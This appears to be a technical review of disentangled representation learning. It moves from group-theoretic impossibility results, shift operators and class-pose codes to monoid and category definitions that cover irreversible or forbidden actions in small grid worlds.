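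Continuous groups have related problems. Many systems deal with rotation by first turning each input to a standard position. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that in d ≥ 2 dimensions, no continuous rule can do this for all lists of d or more points, such as the atoms of a molecule. In the plane, for example, we could turn each list until its first point lies directly to the right of the centre. But when the first point moves through the centre, the other points suddenly turn by 180° in the standard position.

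Training can also introduce discontinuities where a continuous solution exists. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023) describes encoders trained to map pictures of a rotating L-shaped block to a circle. The block has no rotational symmetry, so the perfect code is continuous. But the network first maps the pictures to a path in the plane, and during training this path can cross itself in a figure eight. Projecting it onto the circle then produces discontinuities.

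### What the theorem assumes

Bouchacourt and colleagues present their theorem as a result about the 2018 definition. Their appendix, however, uses four conditions on the pose part f_E and the identity part f_I:

1. f_E(gx) = g·f_E(x) for every transformation g and image x.
2. If x₁ and x₂ come from different orbits, some g satisfies f_E(x₁) = g·f_E(x₂).
3. f_I(gx) = f_I(x) for every g and x.
4. If x₁ and x₂ come from different orbits, f_I(x₁) ≠ f_I(x₂).

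The 2018 definition is weaker, since with a single group, the encoder that returns each image unchanged meets all its conditions. The group acts on the codes exactly as it acts on the images, so the encoder is equivariant, and the only subgroup has the whole code as its part. This encoder is also continuous and loses no information, so the theorem does not apply to the definition as literally stated.

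Condition 2, which requires the pose part to reveal nothing about identity, is the real addition to the 2018 definition. That definition already implies conditions 1 and 3 if we reserve a part of the code that no transformation may change. Condition 4 follows from the other three if different images have different codes. Suppose two images from different orbits had the same identity part. Condition 2 would let us transform one of them until the pose parts matched too. Two different images would then share a code, which contradicts that assumption.

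Many people did hope for this, because it would let them read the angle of any digit from the same few numbers. Adding a subgroup that changes shapes does not make the 2018 definition require it. The definition's third condition would then stop changes of shape from affecting the pose part, but the new transformations would have to commute with rotations, and a transformation that commutes with rotations cannot remove a symmetry. If a 120° turn leaves an equilateral triangle unchanged, it also leaves unchanged any image that a new transformation produces from the triangle. The definition therefore never requires the triangle and a letter F to share one set of poses, so the theorem refutes a common hope about disentangling without refuting the definition.

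### Rotated digits and 2,000 shapes

Bouchacourt and colleagues also tested whether models separate pose from identity on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with each digit in ten orientations. They trained a plain VAE, a β-VAE and a CCI-VAE. When the images showed only 4s, a single latent mostly controlled rotation. When they showed all ten digits, rotation changed many latents in every model. The researchers also checked whether these changes lay in a small subspace at an angle to the latent axes, and found that they did not.

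The next model got much more help. It received pairs of pictures and the angle between them, rotated the first two numbers of the code by that angle, and left the others unchanged. It succeeded with some digits and failed with others. The researchers then trained it on 2,000 random shapes, each made by joining five random points with straight lines. For many shapes, the model output a different, stereotyped shape.

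These failures are consistent with the theorem but do not show that topology caused them. Bouchacourt and colleagues concede that a larger model trained for longer might succeed. The theorem concerns all possible images, whereas the test used only 20,000, showing 2,000 shapes in ten orientations each. If none of the shapes is exactly symmetric, some continuous encoder separates pose from identity on all of these images, though its output may have to change very sharply between similar ones. The test also limited rotation to two numbers of the code, while the 2018 definition allows each part as many as it needs.

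### Diagonal stripes

A stronger case against separate parts assumes neither continuity nor a pose part free of identity. It uses 3 × 3 images whose edges wrap around, with one subgroup shifting them horizontally and another vertically. The two kinds of shift commute and form a direct product, so the definition applies.

Let S₀ be the image whose bright pixels are those where the column and row numbers add up to a multiple of 3. These pixels, (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), form a diagonal stripe. Shifting S₀ right or shifting it up gives the same new image, S₁, so shifting S₀ right and then down leaves it unchanged.

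The stabiliser of S₀ is not a product of horizontal and vertical shifts, so the problem of the lamp with two switches arises again. If a code has a separate part for each kind of shift, the shift to the right must on its own leave the code of S₀ unchanged. S₀, S₁ and the third copy, S₂, therefore have the same code, although S₀ and S₁ are visibly different.

Diagonal stripes on an N × N image of any size are unchanged by the shift (k, −k), and the same argument applies. A checkerboard with an even number of rows and columns is also unchanged by a shift of one step right and one step up, but shifting it only one step right swaps black and white.

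With linear disentangling, a linear encoder can keep only the total brightness of each column and each row of a 3 × 3 image. This is because shifts rearrange the image's nine pixels just as they rearrange the entries of the one-hot code for a 3 × 3 grid, where linear disentangling also leaves only the column and row totals. S₀, S₁ and S₂ each have one bright pixel in every column and every row, so their totals are equal and the encoder cannot distinguish them. The same is true of many other pairs of images.

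One reply is that an encoder needs to handle only the images that occur. In a world with a single bright pixel, no image is striped, so the problem never arises. But images of window blinds and tiled floors come close to being striped. If a continuous encoder meets the conditions on all images, it must give nearly the same code to an almost perfectly striped image and its shifted copies. The definition is again partly right about the world, because moving perfect diagonal stripes right changes the image in the same way as moving them up.

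### Operators that act on the whole code

Bouchacourt and colleagues propose to drop the requirement that each subgroup act on its own part of the code. In their definition, a group is factorised into subgroups if every member is a product g₁g₂…gₙ with one factor from each subgroup, and any two subgroups share only the do-nothing transformation. The subgroups need not commute. Turns about x, y and z fit this definition, because every rotation in three dimensions is a turn about x, followed by one about y and one about z. A representation is disentangled if the encoder is equivariant and the model has a separate operator for each subgroup. Each operator may change the whole code, so they call these operators *distributed*.

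Their main example is the *shift operator*. Suppose a transformation returns every image to its start after K steps. The model divides the code into blocks of K numbers, and each step moves every number one place along its block, with the last number returning to the front. With K = 3, one step turns

(z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄, z₅, z₆) into (z₃, z₁, z₂, z₆, z₄, z₅).

This operator works with a simple encoder, a single matrix W. The matrix φₖ applies k steps to an image, and the matrix ψₖ applies k steps to a code. Equivariance requires Wφₖ = ψₖW for every k. By a standard theorem, an invertible W with this property exists exactly when φₖ and ψₖ have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) for every k.

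A wrapped shift that moves every pixel has trace 0, because no pixel contributes to its own new value. The shift operator also has trace 0, because it moves every number in the code. When k = 0, both matrices are the identity, so the traces match in both cases and a suitable W exists. The same is approximately true for rotating an image, which leaves only the centre in place.

In contrast, suppose an operator rotates two numbers of an 800-number code by 36° and leaves the other 798 unchanged. Its trace is about 799.6, so no invertible linear encoder can match it to a rotation of the image. The all-black image is not a problem for the shift operator, because the image's code is the zero vector, which every step leaves unchanged.

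The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructed test images.

| Images and changes | Operator on two numbers | Shift operator | Shift operator, amount of change not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 10 rotations | 0.0208 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| Shapes, 10 horizontal shifts | 0.0352 | 0.0052 | 0.0097 |
| Digits, 10 rotations | 0.0660 | 0.0004 | 0.0035 |
| Digits, 10 horizontal shifts | 0.0838 | 0.0079 | not tested |

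In the last column, the model had to infer the amount of change by comparing the two codes. It still needed pairs of images, and the designers had to choose the number of steps in a cycle. Ten steps, the true number, worked best for rotations, but 21 worked better than ten for shifts.

To handle several transformations, the researchers applied one shift operator after another, with a trained matrix between them. This worked for four quarter turns combined with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, where the turns do not commute with the shifts. The errors were 0.0049 on shapes and 0.004 on digits.

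With only one kind of transformation, the shift operator doesn't conflict with the 2018 definition, which allows a single subgroup to change the whole code. With more than one kind, the two approaches differ. Bouchacourt and colleagues show that the correct operator for horizontal and vertical shifts is the tensor product of the operators for each direction. With five shifts in each direction, it has 25 irreducible pieces, 16 of which change under both kinds of shift. The 2018 linear definition excludes these mixed pieces, but without them a code can't distinguish shifted copies of diagonal stripes.

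### What the separate parts were for

The new definition is too broad because raw pixels count as disentangled under it. The encoder that returns each image unchanged is equivariant for every group that acts on images, and the transformations themselves can serve as the operators. In effect, the new definition keeps the first two conditions of the 2018 definition and replaces the third with a list of named operators.

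If every operator changes the whole code, we lose much of what people wanted from disentangling. Nobody can read an object's colour from one part of the code, a learner that needs only the colour cannot ignore the rest, and even finding an object's pose takes a search.

Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, carry out such a search. Their model encodes a digit, applies every possible amount of rotation or shift to the code, and classifies the digit by finding the best match among stored codes of digits in a standard pose. They trained the model on five of ten rotation angles, or five of fourteen shifts along an axis. Outside the training range, an ordinary network became much less accurate, while the models with operators lost little accuracy. In another test, the training digits were shifted horizontally or vertically but never both, and the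 model still recognised digits under most combinations of the two shifts.

Separate parts are therefore not the only way to generalise to new combinations. A model with unrestricted matrices had failed at a similar task in experiments by Dang-Nhu and colleagues. Dinh and Deny restricted their matrices, either by fixing a shift operator in advance or by penalising a learned operator that did not return to its start after 70 steps. The true rotations and shifts meet this requirement because 70 is a multiple of both 10 and 14, although Dinh and Deny say they did not have to tailor the number to the true cycle. With 64 steps, the penalty would have penalised the correct operator.

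Dinh and Deny used small digits on chequered backgrounds. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such methods generalise this way on large, complex data sets. They also don't know which layer of a network should contain the operators, or how far outside the training range an operator remains reliable.

### Giving each image a class and a pose

Another approach keeps separate parts and builds the group into the code. *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* (Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues, 2023) uses codes of the form (e, g). The class e identifies the orbit, and no transformation changes it. The pose g is a member of the group, and a transformation h changes it to hg. If the group is a direct product, the pose splits into parts that match the factors, so the code is disentangled in the 2018 sense. For SO(3), the pose remains a single part.

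They assume that the action is free, meaning that only the do-nothing transformation leaves any image unchanged. Each orbit is then a copy of the group. They prove that an equivariant encoder loses no information if it also gives different orbits different classes. The learned poses can differ from the true ones only in the choice of a reference pose for each class.

Bouchacourt and colleagues proved that this separation of pose from identity is impossible for continuous encoders on all images. Marchetti and colleagues avoid the conflict by restricting the data to a few separate classes, such as three models of chair, so no sequence of images in the data changes gradually from one class into another.

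Even so, the encoder's output must jump somewhere. For rotations in a plane, the network outputs an ordinary number, which the model wraps around a circle to get an angle. As an object makes a full turn, this number has to rise from 0° towards 360° and then jump back to 0°.

The jump did little harm in their tests. They applied 20 rotations in a row to the code of a chair and checked whether the result was closer to the code of the correct picture than to any of 32 random codes. It was closer to the correct code in 94% of cases, compared with 78% for a model that learned its own rule for transforming codes. A code of three numbers, which each rotation multiplied by a 3 × 3 matrix, reached 87%. That code cannot record the full orientation, because turning a vector about its own direction does not change it. Nine numbers, arranged as a rotation matrix, would avoid this problem.

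A free action excludes symmetric objects. A follow-up paper, *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers*, removes this restriction by making the pose a set of group members. For an equilateral triangle, the pose is the set {θ, θ + 120°, θ + 240°}. A turn by 120° moves each angle to the next, so it leaves both the set and the picture unchanged. The network outputs a fixed number of group members, and a penalty pulls them together so that the set is no larger than necessary. The designers must set this number to at least the size of the stabiliser, which is the set of group members that leave the picture unchanged.

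In tests on symmetric objects, the model had to pick the code of the transformed picture from a batch of 20. On pictures of one to five arrows arranged like spokes, a model with one pose succeeded 37% of the time, and a model with five poses 88%. On a tetrahedron, a cube and an icosahedron, which have 12, 24 and 60 rotational symmetries, the success rate rose from 12% with one pose to 80% with 80 poses. The method does not cover cones, cylinders or spheres, because infinitely many rotations leave them unchanged.

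These sets do not remove the jump near symmetric images. A perfect triangle has three orientations, but a triangle with one corner slightly out of place has only one. A possible remedy, suggested by Dym and colleagues' solution for standard positions, is to allow several orientations at once and give each a weight that depends continuously on the input. An almost perfect triangle could then have three orientations whose weights become equal as the triangle becomes perfect.

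The follow-up paper also states that equivariant codes that lose no information are guaranteed to be disentangled. This is true for free actions, but not for all the actions it covers. One of its tests uses two wheels of arrows that turn independently. Each wheel has its own symmetries, so the stabiliser is a product and the code can have a separate part for each wheel. The stabiliser of an image of diagonal stripes is not a product. If we measure shifts from S₀, the pose of S₀ is the set of shifts {(0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1)}, and the pose of S₁ is {(1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 2)}. These sets distinguish the two images. But if we store the horizontal and vertical shifts in separate parts, both parts contain {0, 1, 2} for both images, and we lose the pairing of horizontal and vertical shifts that distinguishes them.

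## What if the world's changes do not form a group?

Every member of a group has an inverse that undoes it, but many ordinary changes have none. An agent that eats an apple cannot get it back. Other actions work only in some places. For example, a step to the left does nothing if a wall is in the way. Stepping back after pushing a block doesn't undo the push, because the block stays where it is. The 2018 definition requires the transformations to form a group, so it doesn't cover these changes.

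Caselles-Dupré and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that some changes, such as eating an item, belong to no group of symmetries because they might be irreversible. They also considered adding an object to their world of a moving disc. The group structure would then break down near the object, but elsewhere the disc would move as before. They suggested using these local symmetries to learn an approximately disentangled representation, but did not try it.

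### When actions form a group

In *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (2023; revised version in *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), Dean, Alonso and Mondragón worked out exactly when an agent's actions form a group. They start from a list of basic actions, including doing nothing, and treat two sequences of actions as the same element if both have the same effect in every state.

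On a 2 × 2 grid whose edges wrap around, "left" and "right" both move the agent to the other column, so they count as one element. "Up" and "down" likewise count as one. Every sequence of moves has the same effect as one of four elements: do nothing, change column, change row, or change both. Each element is its own inverse, so the four form a group.

Dean and colleagues proved that the elements form a group acting on the states exactly when two conditions hold:

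- **Unrestricted actions.** Every action has a result in every state.
- **Inverse actions.** Every element has one inverse that works in all states.

The other requirements for a group hold automatically, because the agent can always do nothing and can always follow one sequence of actions with another. Conversely, a group action requires every transformation to have a result in every state, and every inverse to undo its transformation in every state.

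If the world has finitely many states and every action is available in every state, a simpler test for inverses is to check that no action takes two different states to the same state. An action that passes only rearranges the states. Repeating it enough times returns every state to its original place, so one fewer repetition undoes the action.

### Adding one wall

If a wall separates the two cells of the top row and a blocked move does nothing, the agent can still get from one cell to the other by going round the edge. The table gives the result of each move.

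| Agent's cell | Up or down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ (top left) | w₂ | w₁ | w₀ |
| w₁ (top right) | w₃ | w₁ | w₀ |
| w₂ (bottom left) | w₀ | w₃ | w₃ |
| w₃ (bottom right) | w₁ | w₂ | w₂ |

The action "left" has no inverse, even though the agent can reverse every move from any given state. If the agent goes left from w₀, it arrives at w₁, and going right takes it back. If it tries to go left from w₁, it stays there, and doing nothing reverses the move. A single inverse for "left" would have to take w₁ to w₀ and also leave it at w₁, which is impossible.

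The order of moves now matters too. From w₁, moving left and then down leads to w₃, because the wall blocks the move left. Moving down and then left leads to w₂.

Dean and colleagues wrote an algorithm that tries longer and longer sequences of actions until none has a new effect. With the wall, it finds 26 elements instead of four. We can check this number by grouping the elements by which states they merge. Two elements (do nothing and change row) keep all four states distinct, 16 merge the two cells of only one row, and eight merge the two cells of each row.

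Another common approach is to forbid blocked moves. The wall world then has 59 elements, because two sequences count as different if one is allowed in a state where the other is not. "Left" and "right" undo each other wherever they are allowed. But "left, then right" is not the same element as doing nothing, because it is not allowed in w₁.

### Pushing a block and eating an item

Two further examples use a ring of four cells. In one, the agent shares the ring with a block it can push, which gives 12 states and 17 elements. Suppose the block is just to the agent's right. A step right moves both, and a step left then moves only the agent, so it doesn't restore the original state. The agent can restore it by instead taking three more steps right, which pushes the block all the way round. If the block had started two cells away, a single step left would have undone the step right. So every move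 is again reversible from any given state, but "right" has no inverse that works in every state.

In the other example, the agent can eat an item in one of the cells. There are eight states, four with the item and four without. If trying to eat elsewhere does nothing, there are 64 elements. Each is determined by how far the agent ends up from its starting cell (four possibilities) and by the set of starting cells from which it eats the item along the way (2⁴ = 16 possibilities). If eating elsewhere is forbidden, only 20 elements remain. Four of them only move the agent. The other 16 include eating, and each of those is possible from only one starting cell.

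| World | States | Elements if impossible actions do nothing | Elements if they are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 grid | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| grid with a wall | 4 | 26 | 59 |
| ring with a block | 12 | 17 | 17 |
| ring with an item | 8 | 64 | 20 |

The plain grid and the ring with a block have no impossible actions, so their two counts are equal. The figures of 59 and 20 are not quite comparable, because the 59 includes an element that the 20 leaves out. This element represents all sequences that are impossible from every state, such as eating the item twice.

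Forbidding impossible actions makes the structure larger in one world and smaller in another. The structure that a representation should reflect depends partly on the designer's conventions, as it does with the choice of an agent's buttons.

### The definition without inverses

A *monoid* is like a group, except that its members need not have inverses. If every action is available in every state, the elements always form a monoid. When some actions are forbidden, Dean and colleagues use a *small category*, which consists of a set of objects and a set of arrows between them. Two arrows combine only if the first ends where the second begins. A monoid is a small category with one object, and a group is a monoid in which every arrow has an inverse.

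The equivariance condition for a monoid looks the same as before:

f(a·w) = a·f(w)

for every element a and state w. Zhang and Sugiyama also state equivariance in a form that covers monoids. One of their examples is ranking, where a function has to preserve order but the steps up the scale need no inverses.

In a category with several objects, the encoder can have a separate component for each object. Dean and colleagues write one equation per object, with the same component on both sides. This is correct only for arrows that return to the object they started from. For an arrow a from one object to another, the standard condition is

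f_end(a·w) = a·f_start(w).

Their definition of disentangling also stays the same, except that the elements may form a product of monoids or categories instead of groups. Each factor may still change only its own part of the code.

For example, suppose an agent carrying a biscuit moves round a ring of three cells. Its state is (x, e), where x is the cell and e is 0 before eating and 1 afterwards. If trying to eat again does nothing, there are 3 × 2 = 6 possible changes, each combining a move of zero, one or two cells with eating or not eating. The code (x, e) is disentangled because a step changes only x, and eating sets e to 1 wherever the agent is. The 2018 definition could not include eating, which takes both e = 0 and e = 1 to 1 and so cannot be undone.

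The code (ωˣ, 1 − e), with ω = exp(2πi/3), gives a linear version. A step multiplies the first number by ω, and eating multiplies the second by 0.

Dean and colleagues also show that if the encoder splits into matching components, each part has its own equivariance condition, and they conclude that different algorithms could learn different parts. Their argument assumes that the encoder splits, but in the biscuit world this follows from the other conditions. Eating the biscuit must not change the part of the code for position, so that part must be the same with and without the biscuit. Similarly, the part for the biscuit must be the same in every cell.

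### Wider scope, but few separate parts

The biscuit example works because the agent can eat anywhere. If the item lies in a particular cell, as in Dean and colleagues' example, whether "eat" changes anything depends on the agent's position, so a code with one part for position and another for the item fails. The wall causes a similar failure because the effect of "left" on the column depends on the row.

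Choosing other factors does not help, because when impossible actions do nothing, none of the three worlds with a wall, a block or an item has a monoid that is a product of smaller monoids. The block world's monoid has 17 elements, and since the size of a product is the product of its factors' sizes, a monoid with a prime number of elements cannot be split this way. The argument for the other two worlds is longer and relies on the fact that elements of different factors must commute. The generalised definition covers all three worlds, but it puts everything into one part of the code, as the 2018 definition does with rotations in three dimensions.

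For the item, we can get separate parts by applying the original definition only to the agent's moves. Dean and colleagues observe that eating takes the agent from one "reversible plane" to another. The agent moves round the same ring before and after, so the moves alone form a group. A code with one part for position and another for whether the item is still there meets the definition for that group, but the definition then doesn't cover eating. Dean and colleagues leave open when, in general, reversible and irreversible actions can have separate parts.

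### What inverses made possible

Without inverses, researchers also lose some useful theory. The test for linear disentanglement relies on a finite group's matrices splitting into irreducible pieces. With a group, researchers can also compare a trained model's matrices with the expected pieces, as with Forward-VAE's near-rotations.

Matrices for a monoid may not split in this way. For example, a lamp with separate "on" and "off" buttons has two states, which we can encode as (1, 0) for on and (0, 1) for off. The "on" button sends (a, b) to (a + b, 0), and the "off" button sends it to (0, a + b). Both operations are matrices, and both send every vector with a + b = 0 to zero, so these vectors form a line that is an irreducible piece. To split the plane, we would need a second line that both buttons map to itself. That line would have to contain (1, 0), because "on" sends every vector outside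 the first line to a nonzero multiple of (1, 0). It would also have to contain (0, 1), because "off" sends the same vectors to nonzero multiples of (0, 1), and no line through the origin contains both.

Some methods also fail when a transformation has no inverse. Computing the D_LSBD score starts with undoing the transformation that produced each picture, which is then impossible. Quessard and colleagues' method represents every action as a rotation of the codes. A rotation never sends two different codes to the same one, so it can't represent an action like eating. An unrestricted matrix can, so a model that learns one for each action could in principle learn to represent eating.

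### Has anyone trained a model on the general version?

Dean and colleagues did not train a model. The closest attempt is an earlier paper, *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*, in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined disentangling for products of monoids. They argued that groups are too restrictive because, for example, enlarging the largest object in a data set should not turn it into the smallest.

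The EDT method trains networks to edit one property of a picture at a time. It penalises edits to different properties if their order changes the result, and edits to the same property if they don't combine correctly. For example, five edits of one unit should match one edit of five units. It then trains a predictor whose output for each property should change only when that property is edited.

In one test, the training pictures showed all ten digits in red but only zeros in four other colours. On the 36 missing combinations of digit and colour, EDT recognised 98% of the digits, compared with 57% for ordinary training. But MixStyle, a simpler method that mixes image styles, reached 97%. The gap between the two was larger on dSprites, where EDT misclassified 5% of the shapes and MixStyle 60%. EDT's error rose to 14% without the penalties for order and combination, so the algebraic structure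 helped.

This covers only part of the general version. The networks predicted known labels, and the designers specified by hand how each change acts on those labels. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that every edit must be applicable to every picture, which excludes forbidden actions.

Later work on world models, which predict the results of actions, has mostly addressed equivariance. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trains an encoder together with a model that predicts the next code. Its theorem about how actions combine does not require inverses or a do-nothing action, but in the example illustrating it, the actions shift the codes by roughly constant amounts, and such shifts have inverses. Two other papers from 2026, *World Models as Group Actions* and *Geometric Priors for Generalizable World Models via Vector Symbolic Architecture*, still assume that the actions form or generate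 a group. *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (2025) develops a theory of neural networks for monoids and other categories. None of these papers trains a disentangled code for a world with irreversible and forbidden actions.

Two of the researchers behind the 2023 framework returned to local symmetries in *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón, 2026). The paper uses a *groupoid*, a category in which every arrow has an inverse but not every pair of arrows can be combined. Its agent crosses a wrap-around grid with obstacles and sees only the 3 × 3 patch around it. When the agent recognises a patch, even if the patch is rotated, it reuses the value it learned there for each move. It stores these values in a table and does not train an encoder.

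In a 50 × 50 grid with many obstacles, this agent at first learned more slowly than a standard Q-learning agent, which learns a separate value for each move in each state, but soon overtook it. In sparse grids, where most patches are empty and look the same, it tended to overgeneralise. Identical patches don't always have the same best move, since the best moves from two patches on opposite sides of the goal may be opposite.
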